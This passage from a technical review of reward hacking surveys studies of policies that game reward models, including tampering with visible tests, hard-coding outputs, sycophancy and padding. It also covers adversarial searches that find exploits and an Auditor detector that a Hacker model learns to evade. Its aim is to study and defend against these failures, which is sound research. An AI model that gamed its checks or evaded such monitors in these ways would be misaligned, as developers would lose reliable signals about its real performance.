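| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
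| No write access, no remedy | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

An example helps explain the gap between the two versions. If half the answers in a group are hacks, all with the same high shortcut score, each hack has z = 1. At α = 2, the setting in the table, the subtractive version cuts a hack's reward from 3.5 to 1.5. An honest attempt that compiles but fails earns only 0.5, so training keeps reinforcing the hack. The multiplicative version cuts the hack's reward to −1.6. At α = 1 it would cut the reward only to 0.9, which is more than the honest failure earns, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0 percent of the time at that setting.

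At α = 2, the multiplicative version therefore removes the whole reward from every answer with an above-average shortcut score, including correct solutions. This did little harm in training without write access, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of problems with the penalty and 15.2 percent without it. The method also cut hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

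The judge model did nearly as well at reducing hacking, and it needs no access to activations. Wu and Tang asked it only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluator, without describing the exploit. They write that the shortcut score comes from the last token of the prompt, but that token is the same for every answer in a rollout group, which would make every z zero. The code presumably uses the answer as well, but anyone reproducing the result would need to check. Wu and Tang note that in a real system it would be simpler to deny write access to the tests. Their experiment covers one planted exploit in models of at most 8 billion parameters, and even the best version left 15 to 25 percent of answers hacked.

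### A teacher that overrates repetition

An exploit can also take over when no reward model or test suite is involved. In *on-policy distillation*, a small student model writes answers and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token of them. The teacher writes nothing itself. The advantage of a token is

log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

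If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.41. The teacher's probabilities thus act as the proxy reward. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a run where this worked with one where it failed.

In the successful run, the student's accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 20.9 to 37.1 percent, but the researchers found no sign that it had learned to solve new problems. Whenever the trained student solved a problem that the original had missed in 256 attempts, they gave the original 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand. No problem remained that only the trained student could solve. The comparison is uneven because they searched harder for the original's successes than for the trained student's, but the result fits the view that training made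 existing good answers more common.

The failed run likewise made rare bad answers common. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher scored a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had received no fine-tuning. At first, 4.1 percent of the student's answers to the AIME problems hit the length limit and 4.2 percent were severely repetitive. After 100 rounds, 99.4 percent hit the limit and 38 percent were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit only 2.1 percent of the time and were never severely repetitive, so inspecting them would have given no warning. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, so the "collapse" was in the form of its answers rather than in measured accuracy.

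The fault was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the average advantage the teacher gave them, then divided them into tenths. In the successful pairing, answers in the higher tenths were more often correct and shorter. In the failed pairing, they were more often overlong and repetitive, and almost none were correct. This is probably because repetition makes text predictable, so a teacher that would never start repeating a phrase can still give each further repetition a high probability. Ranking a sample of answers takes little compute compared with a training run.

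The researchers tried two remedies without changing the teacher. The first, *masking*, left out of the update every answer that reached the length limit. The run began to degenerate as before and then recovered, although only about 10 percent of answers still contributed to training. Average accuracy over four sets of competition problems was 3.08 percentage points higher than without masking. The gain was 2.58 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 0.51 points with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, for which accuracy was lower on two of the four sets.

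The second remedy was to start from a student that had already been fine-tuned on example answers and rarely produced the repetitive text. That run never degenerated and reached 16.38 percent average accuracy, compared with 10.16 percent for the original run. Some of this advantage comes from starting with a better student. Both remedies target one known fault, and Cui and colleagues offer them as tests of their explanation, not as general solutions.

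### Narrow outputs and cautious starting points

In both runs the student's answers to a given problem became more alike, mildly in the successful run and sharply in the failed one. Image generators tuned on a reward narrow in the same way. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, 800 each for variety in people's identities, artistic style, layout and tone. The paper describes generators that score well on automated measures of preference but produce the same faces, style or overexposed look for very different prompts. It traces this to biases in the reward model. HPS-v2.1, a popular reward model, overrates smooth, glossy pictures. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered its score for a glossy picture, which brought the score closer to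 human judgment.

It is less clear whether a narrow policy is also easier to hack. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it is, and that cautious early training can therefore backfire. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. As with the KL penalty, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They trained three policies this way, each with a different β, then trained each one further with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and accuracy on the problems stood in for true quality.

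A damage score measured how far the proxy reward exceeded accuracy, with each divided by its starting value. The score was the sum of this gap over the run, counting only the points where it was positive. It was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest, so the most conservative early training led to the most hacking by this measure.

This is weak evidence. Three runs would fall in that order by chance one time in six. A larger β also strengthened the penalty in the second stage of training, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The proposed explanation is that a large β narrows the policy, which then writes answers unfamiliar to the reward models and can exploit their errors. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one wrote the answers closest to the reward models' training data.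 The paper's proof that entropy falls as β rises actually derives the opposite. The results supported only the last step of the explanation, as the reward models disagreed more about the conservative policy's answers.

The damage score also has a problem. The gap was mostly negative, and in the lowest-β run it reached about −3 million. The formula gives roughly that figure if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later one had about a third right, because it then divides by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If that happened, the score could register damage in that run only when the model got no answers right, so its low value is weak evidence of how much the model hacked. Sahoo and colleagues call for testing more values of β and more model families. For now, their result is a reason to test a conservative starting policy for exploits, but not to choose a less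 conservative one.

### Instability without an exploit

Some training runs collapse even when the reward contains no exploit. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. Training systems usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. The researchers measured this mismatch by taking the ratio between the two probabilities for each token and calculating the spread of those ratios over all tokens.

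This numerical error grew during training, although one would expect it to stay about the same size, and accuracy eventually declined. Dong and colleagues attribute the growth to a bias in what the training maximises. If the error is correlated with how much each token counts in the update, the effective objective gains an extra term unrelated to correct answers, and the updates then optimise that term as well. They call this "objective-level hacking". The name is confusing because no answer earns an undeserved reward, and in this report's terms it is a form of unstable training.

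Their experiments support the explanation. Adding a standard correction for the mismatch to the training objective slowed the mismatch's growth and improved accuracy on held-out problems, even though the two programs still disagreed. Stricter clipping of individual tokens, which developers use to stabilise training, made the mismatch grow faster. In a stable set-up, making unlikely tokens count 20 percent more, with nothing else changed, was enough to start the growth. Random changes to the weights that averaged out to zero did not start it, which suggests that the cause is bias rather than noise.

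The process reinforces itself because unlikely tokens have the largest mismatch and the gap between them and likely tokens widens during training. Once a run had started to decline, returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent collapse. The mismatch grew by only 2 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model without separate experts, compared with 88 percent in the mixture-of-experts model over the same number of updates. Dong and colleagues do not claim to explain every collapse, and they list the choice of model, data, software and hardware as other possible sources.

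Developers need to distinguish the two failures because a better reward can address an exploit but not a numerical mismatch, which has to be corrected separately. Smooth training curves are not enough to tell them apart. In Cui and colleagues' failed run, the loss and the advantage converged as smoothly as in the successful one, even as the answers filled with repetition. Developers also need to check the high-scoring answers independently and compare the token probabilities that the two programs compute. If the answers are sound but the probabilities are drifting apart, the training software is the more likely cause.

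## Searching a reward model for answers it overrates

A training run will eventually find many of a reward model's exploits, but by then the policy has learned to use them. *Adversarial probing* is a deliberate search for poor answers that the proxy reward scores high. Developers who probe before training can repair or replace the reward model first. The simplest probes check answers that people prepared in advance. Stronger ones keep changing an answer, or train a model to write new ones, until the reward model overrates one.

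### What counts as a found exploit

To tell an exploit from an answer that deserves its high score, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, require two answers to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, such that

R(y₁) > R(y₂) and G(y₁) < G(y₂)

R is the score from the reward model under test. G is the judgment of a person, a strong language model or, in simulations, a gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used. Two similar answers can meet this condition by chance, so in simulations the researchers also applied a stricter test, requiring y₁ to score above the average ordinary answer on R and at least 1.96 standard deviations below it on G.

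Confirming exploits usually takes the most work. People can compare only a small sample of answers, and a judge model may make some of the same mistakes as the reward model. Some methods skip confirmation and assume that an answer is bad because of how they produced it.

### Fixed pairs of good and bad answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a fixed test of 1,203 answer pairs. For 784 of them, two lawyers drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as inventing an authority, skipping a step in the reasoning or removing a necessary caveat. The rewrites kept the original structure and were on average only 1 percent longer, so a reward model could not fail merely by preferring longer answers. Three law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing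 benchmark of answers that are off topic or polished but wrong.

The researchers tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy varied widely by flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in every pair for one kind of broken reasoning, but in only 21 percent of pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat. Greater size helped little, as the 20-billion-parameter model did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

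A fixed test needs only the reward model's scores, and developers can repeat it on every new version. But it covers only the flaws its designers thought of and doesn't adapt to the model under test. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model will behave when a policy searches for high scores.

### Editing out the features that mislead

Liu and colleagues also used the benchmark to repair the reward models without retraining them. Each model's score is η · φ, the weighted sum of features φ described earlier. Their method, HARVE, changes only the weights η.

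For each reward model, they picked the three or four professional categories in which it did worst on a training portion of the pairs. Within each category, they kept the pairs where the flawed answer had scored higher and averaged the difference in features, φ(flawed) − φ(good). Each average gives one "hacking direction". Let P be the projection onto the space that these directions span. The edit is

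new η = η − αPη

The feature difference d for the average pair in a category lies inside that space, so the new difference in score is (1 − α) times the old one. If flawed answers led by 1 point on average, α = 1 produces a tie, and α = 1.25 puts the good answers ahead by 0.25. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models subtract points for features that previously earned them. This could also lower the scores of good answers that share those features.

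Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised the share of correct choices in the target categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The gains in their results table average about 24 points, but the improvement is large either way and appears in all eight models. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same training pairs mixed with general comparisons helped less. In the remaining categories, five models improved and three lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points, although Liu and colleagues write in the text that all eight improved.

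The edit did more than remove a preference for long or elaborate answers. The hacking directions overlapped with a direction for elaborate style, but removing only that style direction lowered accuracy in the target categories by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of the hacking directions that didn't overlap with the style direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7.

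Seven of the eight models improved on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, which weakens this evidence. More importantly, they did not train a policy against any of the edited reward models. The edit corrects choices between existing answers, but a policy might still find some other combination of features that earns a high score.

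### Building a failure one token at a time

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high. Only the bad answers that score too high are exploits, but both kinds of error distort training.

To find an underrated good answer, they start with a policy trained to write answers like those people preferred. At each position, the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. The search adds each one to the unfinished answer, asks the reward model for a score, and picks the token that minimises

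score of the unfinished answer − α × log(policy's probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text readable by favouring probable tokens. The 2025 version of the paper prints a plus sign here, which would favour improbable tokens, but the later workshop version has the minus sign. To find an overrated bad answer, the researchers train another policy on the same comparisons with the labels reversed. The search then picks tokens that maximise the score plus the probability term.

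A result counts as a failure if the new good answer scores below the original rejected answer, or the new bad answer scores above the original preferred one. In one example, a user asked how to attack a financial institution's computers. A refusal written in erratic capitals scored −1.21, while two answers that described methods of attack scored 3.28 and 2.08. These scores partly reflected the reward model's data, because the comparison had labelled one of the harmful answers as the better one.

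The researchers applied the search to the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because they thought these influenced its training most. They added the failures they found to the training data with the correct labels and trained a new reward model from scratch. Fine-tuning the old model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 69 to about 52 percent, close to guessing.

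In the AAAI 2026 workshop version of their paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35 to 45 percent on average. They measured robustness by how much accuracy dropped after another model made answers wordier, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words. The new reward models did slightly worse on capitalisation. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could be due to chance.

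The evidence about exploits is weaker than that headline figure suggests. The robustness measure alters the good answer in each pair, so it mainly tests whether a good answer keeps its score despite odd formatting. In the search, the method clearly beat simpler ones at finding underrated good answers, but random changes and prompts to a large language model were as good or better at finding overrated bad ones. Allowing ten candidate tokens instead of five uncovered more overrated bad answers but made the text less readable.

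Training on the new pairs also assumes that the labels are right. Pathmanathan and Huang checked a test sample with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, but no person reviewed the pairs used for training. They don't claim to find every failure, and they suggest that developers could send the search's results to human labellers.

### Training a policy to attack: Adv-RM

Choosing one token at a time is short-sighted, because a token that raises the score of an unfinished answer may lead nowhere. Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, instead trains a whole policy to write exploits. It needs the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The procedure runs as follows:

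1. Start from an ordinary fine-tuned model and train it by reinforcement learning, with R₁ − λR₂ as its reward whenever R₁ exceeds a threshold T. The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's answers to that prompt. Below it, the reward is R₁ minus a large constant.
2. Collect the answers written during this training. Keep those that score above T on R₁ and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above that of ordinary answers.
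3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer that R₁ scores above average. Label the ordinary answer as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model, and repeat until the attack stops working. In the experiments this took two rounds.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which makes a low score from R₂ matter much more than a high score from R₁. With λ = 10, an answer that both models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18, while an answer that R₁ scores at 0.5 and R₂ at −2 earns 20.5. The policy therefore learns to write text that the target, R₁, scores only slightly above average and R₂ scores very low. In the simulated setting, 93 percent of attacks on the training prompts passed the strict test. The share fell to 16 percent with equal weights for the two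 models and to zero without the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of judge confirmed. The last column shows the share that human judges confirmed for a simpler attack, which trains a policy on the target reward for three times as long as is useful.

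| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favored answers without punctuation. The human figures come from 50 examples per method, but the advantage over the simpler attack is far too large to be due to chance.

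The judges agreed closely except on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, where people confirmed 83 percent of the attacks and Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent. Bukharin and colleagues warn that judge models can be vulnerable to the same attacks. The target and this judge both come from the Llama family, which may partly explain the gap. A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have concluded the reward model was fairly robust.

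### Stability after retraining, and its cost

The researchers tested the repair on 8-billion-parameter reward models they trained themselves, not on the three large ones they had successfully attacked. They trained one model conventionally and one with Adv-RM, then used each to train a policy. With the Adv-RM model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with the conventional one. A conventional run reached its best result after about 80 steps, so the extra stability lasts a few hundred steps at most.

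In the simulated setting, Adv-RM only slightly raised the policy's peak quality. Its main benefit was preventing most of the later decline, so it is most useful when developers cannot tell exactly when to stop training. The new reward model's RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, which also suggests that such benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a reward model will remain reliable during training.

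About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. The researchers suspect this is because the examples are too alike. The second round succeeded only in the sense that this attack could no longer find exploits, and a different attack might still find some.

Adv-RM took 672 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 224 for conventional training (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy). Each round of Adv-RM trains one adversarial policy and one new reward model, so it takes as many hours as a conventional run. The search finishes before policy training starts, unlike a live detector, which has to keep up with the policy.

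### When disagreement signals an error

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign that one of them is wrong. To see why, suppose two reward models score an answer as

R₁ = q + s + e₁ and R₂ = q + s + e₂

where q is true quality, s is an error that both share, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. Subtracting gives R₁ − R₂ = e₁ − e₂, so a large disagreement means that at least one model has a large error of its own. Two models trained on the same data usually agree about answers like those in the data. On unfamiliar answers, random differences in their training affect the scores more.

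In their simulation, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and gold quality among ordinary answers. Among Adv-RM's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Large disagreement is therefore useful evidence that an answer is bad, but small disagreement is mostly noise. This counts against the common alternative of subtracting a penalty for disagreement from every answer's reward throughout training.

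The shared error s cancels in the subtraction, however large it is. If every model in an ensemble overrates confident answers, they will all score a confident wrong answer highly and disagree little. Adding more models trained on similar data averages out their separate errors but not the shared one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reported this limit and found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

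Adv-RM's weighting makes this problem worse. R₁ − λR₂ contains (1 − λ)(q + s), so with λ = 10 the attacking policy loses 9 points for every point of shared error. The search therefore avoids the exploits that both models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an exploit if all the reward models overrate it.

They also found that attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, partly because of how the search chose answers. When they attacked the Skywork and 340-billion-parameter models, R₂ was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, so the search selected answers that this third model scored low. The result is therefore weaker evidence that shared errors are uncommon than it seems.

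RewardHackBench is better evidence because nobody selected its pairs for disagreement between models. All eight reward models did poorly on the pairs with missing caveats, scoring the good answer higher only 60 percent of the time on average, and no model exceeded 77 percent. The average was almost the same for one kind of broken reasoning. The eight models come from several families and range widely in size, so an ensemble of them would probably still overrate some overconfident answers. The published rates don't show how often the models fail on the same pair, so we can't tell from them how large the shared error is.

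### Reward models that score each step

For mathematics, developers sometimes use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In principle, this makes it harder to earn reward with a lucky guess. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models under increasing pressure, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the score after the last step is used as the solution's overall score. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so the lowest step score is used instead.

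The first test made fixed changes to existing solutions and covered the two larger models. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved scores by less than 0.1 in most cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. But removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork. Some of these insertions may be harmless. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers exceed 20, which does not necessarily invalidate the calculation that follows.

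In the second test, the researchers used the reward model's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to add to flawed solutions. They placed the tokens after the solution, except for Qwen, where they placed them before it. A gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change in the input, so this search is much more efficient than trial and error. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and tried them on eight from 2025. With 100 tokens, the average score on the new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92 for the small Skywork model, but only from 0.32 to 0.38 for the larger Skywork model, and it fell from 0.29 to 0.25 for Qwen. The successful sequences consisted largely of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus".

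Finally, they trained a small policy with GRPO, using the small Skywork model as the reward in one run and Qwen in the other. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which the reward model did not penalize because it contained no mistake.

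The reward model that withstood the token attack failed completely in training. The policy could avoid writing a solution at all, which the attack could not test because it only added text to flawed solutions. Hacking was also more likely because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve very few AIME problems, so training had few correct answers to reward instead of exploits.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. Their best evidence comes from rewording the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics. For the small Skywork model, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rewording. The drop of 0.169 is 43 percent of the gain, so much of the gain came from wording alone. The other 57 percent remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this part probably doesn't reflect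 better reasoning either. The Qwen result fits the conclusion less well, because that model rewarded the absence of errors, however little the answer contained.

### What each probe requires

| Probe | Access to the reward model | How it decides that an answer is bad | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | Scores only | Experts check each pair in advance | Two scores per pair |
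| HARVE | Features and final weights | Uses labelled pairs from the benchmark | No retraining |
| Decoding search | Scores for unfinished answers | Assumes it from the policy that wrote the answer | Up to five scores per token, then a new reward model |
| Adv-RM | Scores, plus a second reward model | Assumes it from a large disagreement | 224 A100-hours per round |
| Token attack | Gradients | Starts from solutions known to be wrong | Repeated gradient steps on a few solutions |
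| Trial training run | Scores only | Compares answers with an answer key | A short policy run |

A developer who buys access to a closed reward model can usually see only its scores, which rules out HARVE and the token attack. The decoding search becomes expensive, since a 300-token answer can require 1,500 scores.

A lack of labels limits testing more than a lack of access to the reward model. When there is an answer key, a short trial run is probably the most informative test, because it applies the same kind of optimization pressure as the real run and doesn't require testers to predict what the exploit will look like. For open-ended questions, Adv-RM can generate many candidates without new labels, but people should check a sample of them. They should also read some high-scoring answers on which the reward models agree, since those would include any that exploit an error the models share.

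## Training a detector against an adversary

Adv-RM uses the exploits it finds to retrain the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (ARA; Beigi et al., 2026) uses exploits to train a separate detector and leaves the reward model unchanged. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker looks for exploits while another, the Auditor, learns to recognise them. In the second, developers train the policy they want to use, and the Auditor determines how much of each answer's reward counts.

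### The Hacker and the Auditor

PPO trains the Hacker to maximise the proxy reward plus a bonus (weight 0.5) for answers the Auditor classifies as genuine, minus a KL penalty. The bonus makes the Hacker an adversary because, once the Auditor detects an exploit, the Hacker can increase its reward by disguising that exploit or finding another.

The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes as input the 4,096 activations in the reward model's last layer, from which the reward model computes an answer's score. It outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer got that score without reward hacking.

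This can work because answers with different features can receive the same score. Suppose a reward model adds up two features, one for accuracy and one for agreement with the user. An accurate answer with features of 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.9, and so does a flattering one with 0.1 and 0.8. A detector with access to both features can tell these answers apart even though their scores are equal. But because the Auditor relies on the reward model's features, it cannot detect an exploit that the reward model represents in the same way as a genuine answer.

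After 200 warm-up steps, training alternates between five updates of the Hacker and one of the Auditor. A replay buffer stores 1,000 earlier examples for the Auditor to train on again. Without it, the Auditor might learn to detect the Hacker's latest exploit but forget the previous one, which the Hacker could then use again.

### Gating the reward

In the second stage, the policy trains on a gated reward:

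gated reward = R × A^γ

R is the proxy reward, and γ sets how severe the gate is. With γ = 0 the gate has no effect. The researchers report an average A of 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. If both start with R = 0.9 and γ is 2, the genuine answer's reward falls to about 0.71 (0.9 × 0.89²) and the exploit's falls to about 0.04 (0.9 × 0.21²).

Real exploits often score higher than the honest alternative, so the gate has to reverse the order. An exploit ends up below a genuine answer when

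A(exploit) / A(genuine) < (R(genuine) / R(exploit))^(1/γ)

If the exploit scores 0.9 and the genuine answer 0.5, the genuine answer earns more reward only when the ratio of the exploit's confidence to its own is below 0.56 at γ = 1, 0.75 at γ = 2 or 0.82 at γ = 3. A larger γ therefore lets the gate work with a smaller difference in confidence, but it also takes more reward from genuine answers that are wrongly given low confidence. A genuine answer with A = 0.6 keeps 36 percent of its reward at γ = 2 and 22 percent at γ = 3.

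The researchers tried values of γ from 0 to 8. Task performance was best at γ = 2 for sycophancy and length and at γ = 3 for code, and they used those values in their main tests. If they chose γ on the same test questions, the main results are somewhat inflated.

The formula fails when scores can be negative, because multiplying a negative number by a small positive factor raises it. For example, if a genuine answer scores 1 and an exploit scores 2, with the average confidences above and γ = 2, the gated rewards are 0.79 and 0.09, so the genuine answer ranks higher. But if every score is 3 points lower, the gate moves the genuine answer from −2 to −1.58 and the exploit from −1 to −0.04, which widens the exploit's lead from 1 point to about 1.5.

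A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't protect against this, because the zero point on its scale is arbitrary. To get that protection, developers would first have to rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. The ARA researchers may have done so, since the scores in their detection test average about 0.9. But rescaling can nearly erase a clear difference in quality between two good answers. For example, the usual function, the sigmoid σ, turns scores of 4 and 6 into 0.982 and 0.998.

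Wu and Tang tested a multiplicative penalty, which is another form of gating. Its suspicion score comes from the policy's own activations instead of the reward model's. They rewarded code for compiling and passing tests, so a reward of zero was meaningful and no answer had a negative reward before the penalty.

Subtracting a penalty avoids the problem altogether. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, train the policy on

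reward = reward model's score − λ × number of penalties triggered

Where zero falls on the score scale makes no difference here. But a fixed penalty deters an exploit only if the penalty is larger than the exploit's gain, whereas a gate on a positive score lowers the score more for answers that gained more.

### Results on sycophancy, length and code

The ARA researchers tested three kinds of hacking. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. For length, they recorded the average token count and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. In the coding task, the model could see some test cases and could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the checks. GPT-4 classified each solution as honest or gamed, and hidden tests gave the Pass@1 rate, the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

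With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, ARA cut sycophancy from 67.6 percent under ordinary PPO to 36.4 percent, average length from 341 to 157 tokens, and gaming of the code tests from 56.9 to 18.4 percent. Another version of the paper uses the older Llama-2-7B and reports a similar pattern:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Tokens | ROUGE-L | Gaming rate | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
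| Before PPO | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| ODIN (reward model with two outputs) | 51.6% | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1% | 33.5% |
| InfoRM (filters irrelevant features) | 47.2% | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8% | 33.1% |
| Reward model ensemble | 52.8% | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
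| Dropping unusually high scores | 55.1% | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

The sycophancy columns contain the strongest evidence for ARA. Every other remedy reduced sycophancy but lost at least 8 points of helpfulness, while ARA brought sycophancy almost back to its starting level with no visible loss of helpfulness. Less training alone would not explain this result, because it would also have produced a smaller gain in helpfulness.

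ARA beat ordinary PPO only slightly on the utility measures, by 0.4 points on helpfulness, 1.0 on ROUGE-L and 1.6 on Pass@1, averaged over three runs. Differences that small could be due to chance. ROUGE-L is also a weak measure of quality here, since its usual form favours answers close to the reference in length. In the coding test, ARA still left the model gaming almost five times as often as before PPO.

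### When the proxy and true performance part

Under ordinary PPO, the proxy reward kept rising in all three settings while true performance peaked and then declined. They diverged after about 1,000 steps in the code setting, 3,500 in the length setting and 4,000 in the sycophancy setting. The researchers explain this order by how quickly each exploit becomes effective. A model can soon learn to game visible tests, whereas longer answers are better at first, and the habit of agreeing develops gradually.

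The paper's account of the coding run is inconsistent. According to the text, true performance falls below that of the starting model. But in the table, Pass@1 rises under PPO from 28.5 to 34.2 percent, and the training curves use Pass@1 on hidden tests as the measure of true performance. The table may report a checkpoint from before the decline, but then the gaming rate beside it, already 61.3 percent, should come from that checkpoint too.

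The timing is also doubtful. In a separate analysis of the Hacker, all three kinds of hacking stay near their starting levels until about step 1,500, which is 500 steps after the coding curves are supposed to have diverged. Different training runs might explain the gap. For now, it is plausible that the coding curves diverge first, but the step counts are too uncertain to plan around.

### How well the Auditor detects exploits

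To test the Auditor, the researchers collected 500 genuine answers and 500 known exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The test is fair because the proxy reward barely distinguishes the two groups, averaging 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.78 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.34. The Llama-2-7B version of the Auditor averaged 0.82 and 0.19, so the activations held useful information that GPT-4 did not get from the text. However, half of the test answers were exploits, a far higher share than in an early training batch.

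The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. At an AUC of 0.8, a detector ranks one in five pairs of a genuine answer and an exploit in the wrong order. The researchers also report error rates of 4 to 9 percent, which cannot describe the same test. If a detector wrongly flags 9 percent of genuine answers and misses 9 percent of exploits at some threshold, it places 91 percent of each on the correct side. Any genuine answer and exploit that are both on the correct side are also in the correct order, so the AUC must be at least 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. The AUCs for sycophancy and length are below that minimum, and lower error rates would raise it further.

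The average confidences fit the AUCs better than the error rates do. A detector that answered only 0 or 1, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21, would have an AUC of 0.84. Until someone explains the low error rates, developers should assume the weaker performance.

Larger Auditors performed better, up to a size that depended on the type of hacking. Networks of 5 to 10 million parameters reached AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.76 and left much of the hacking in place. Performance levelled off at 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code, and an 85-million-parameter Auditor added less than 2 percent. Length is probably easy to read from the reward model's activations, whereas a coding solution that tampers with its tests can look much like one that doesn't.

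### Transfer between kinds of exploit

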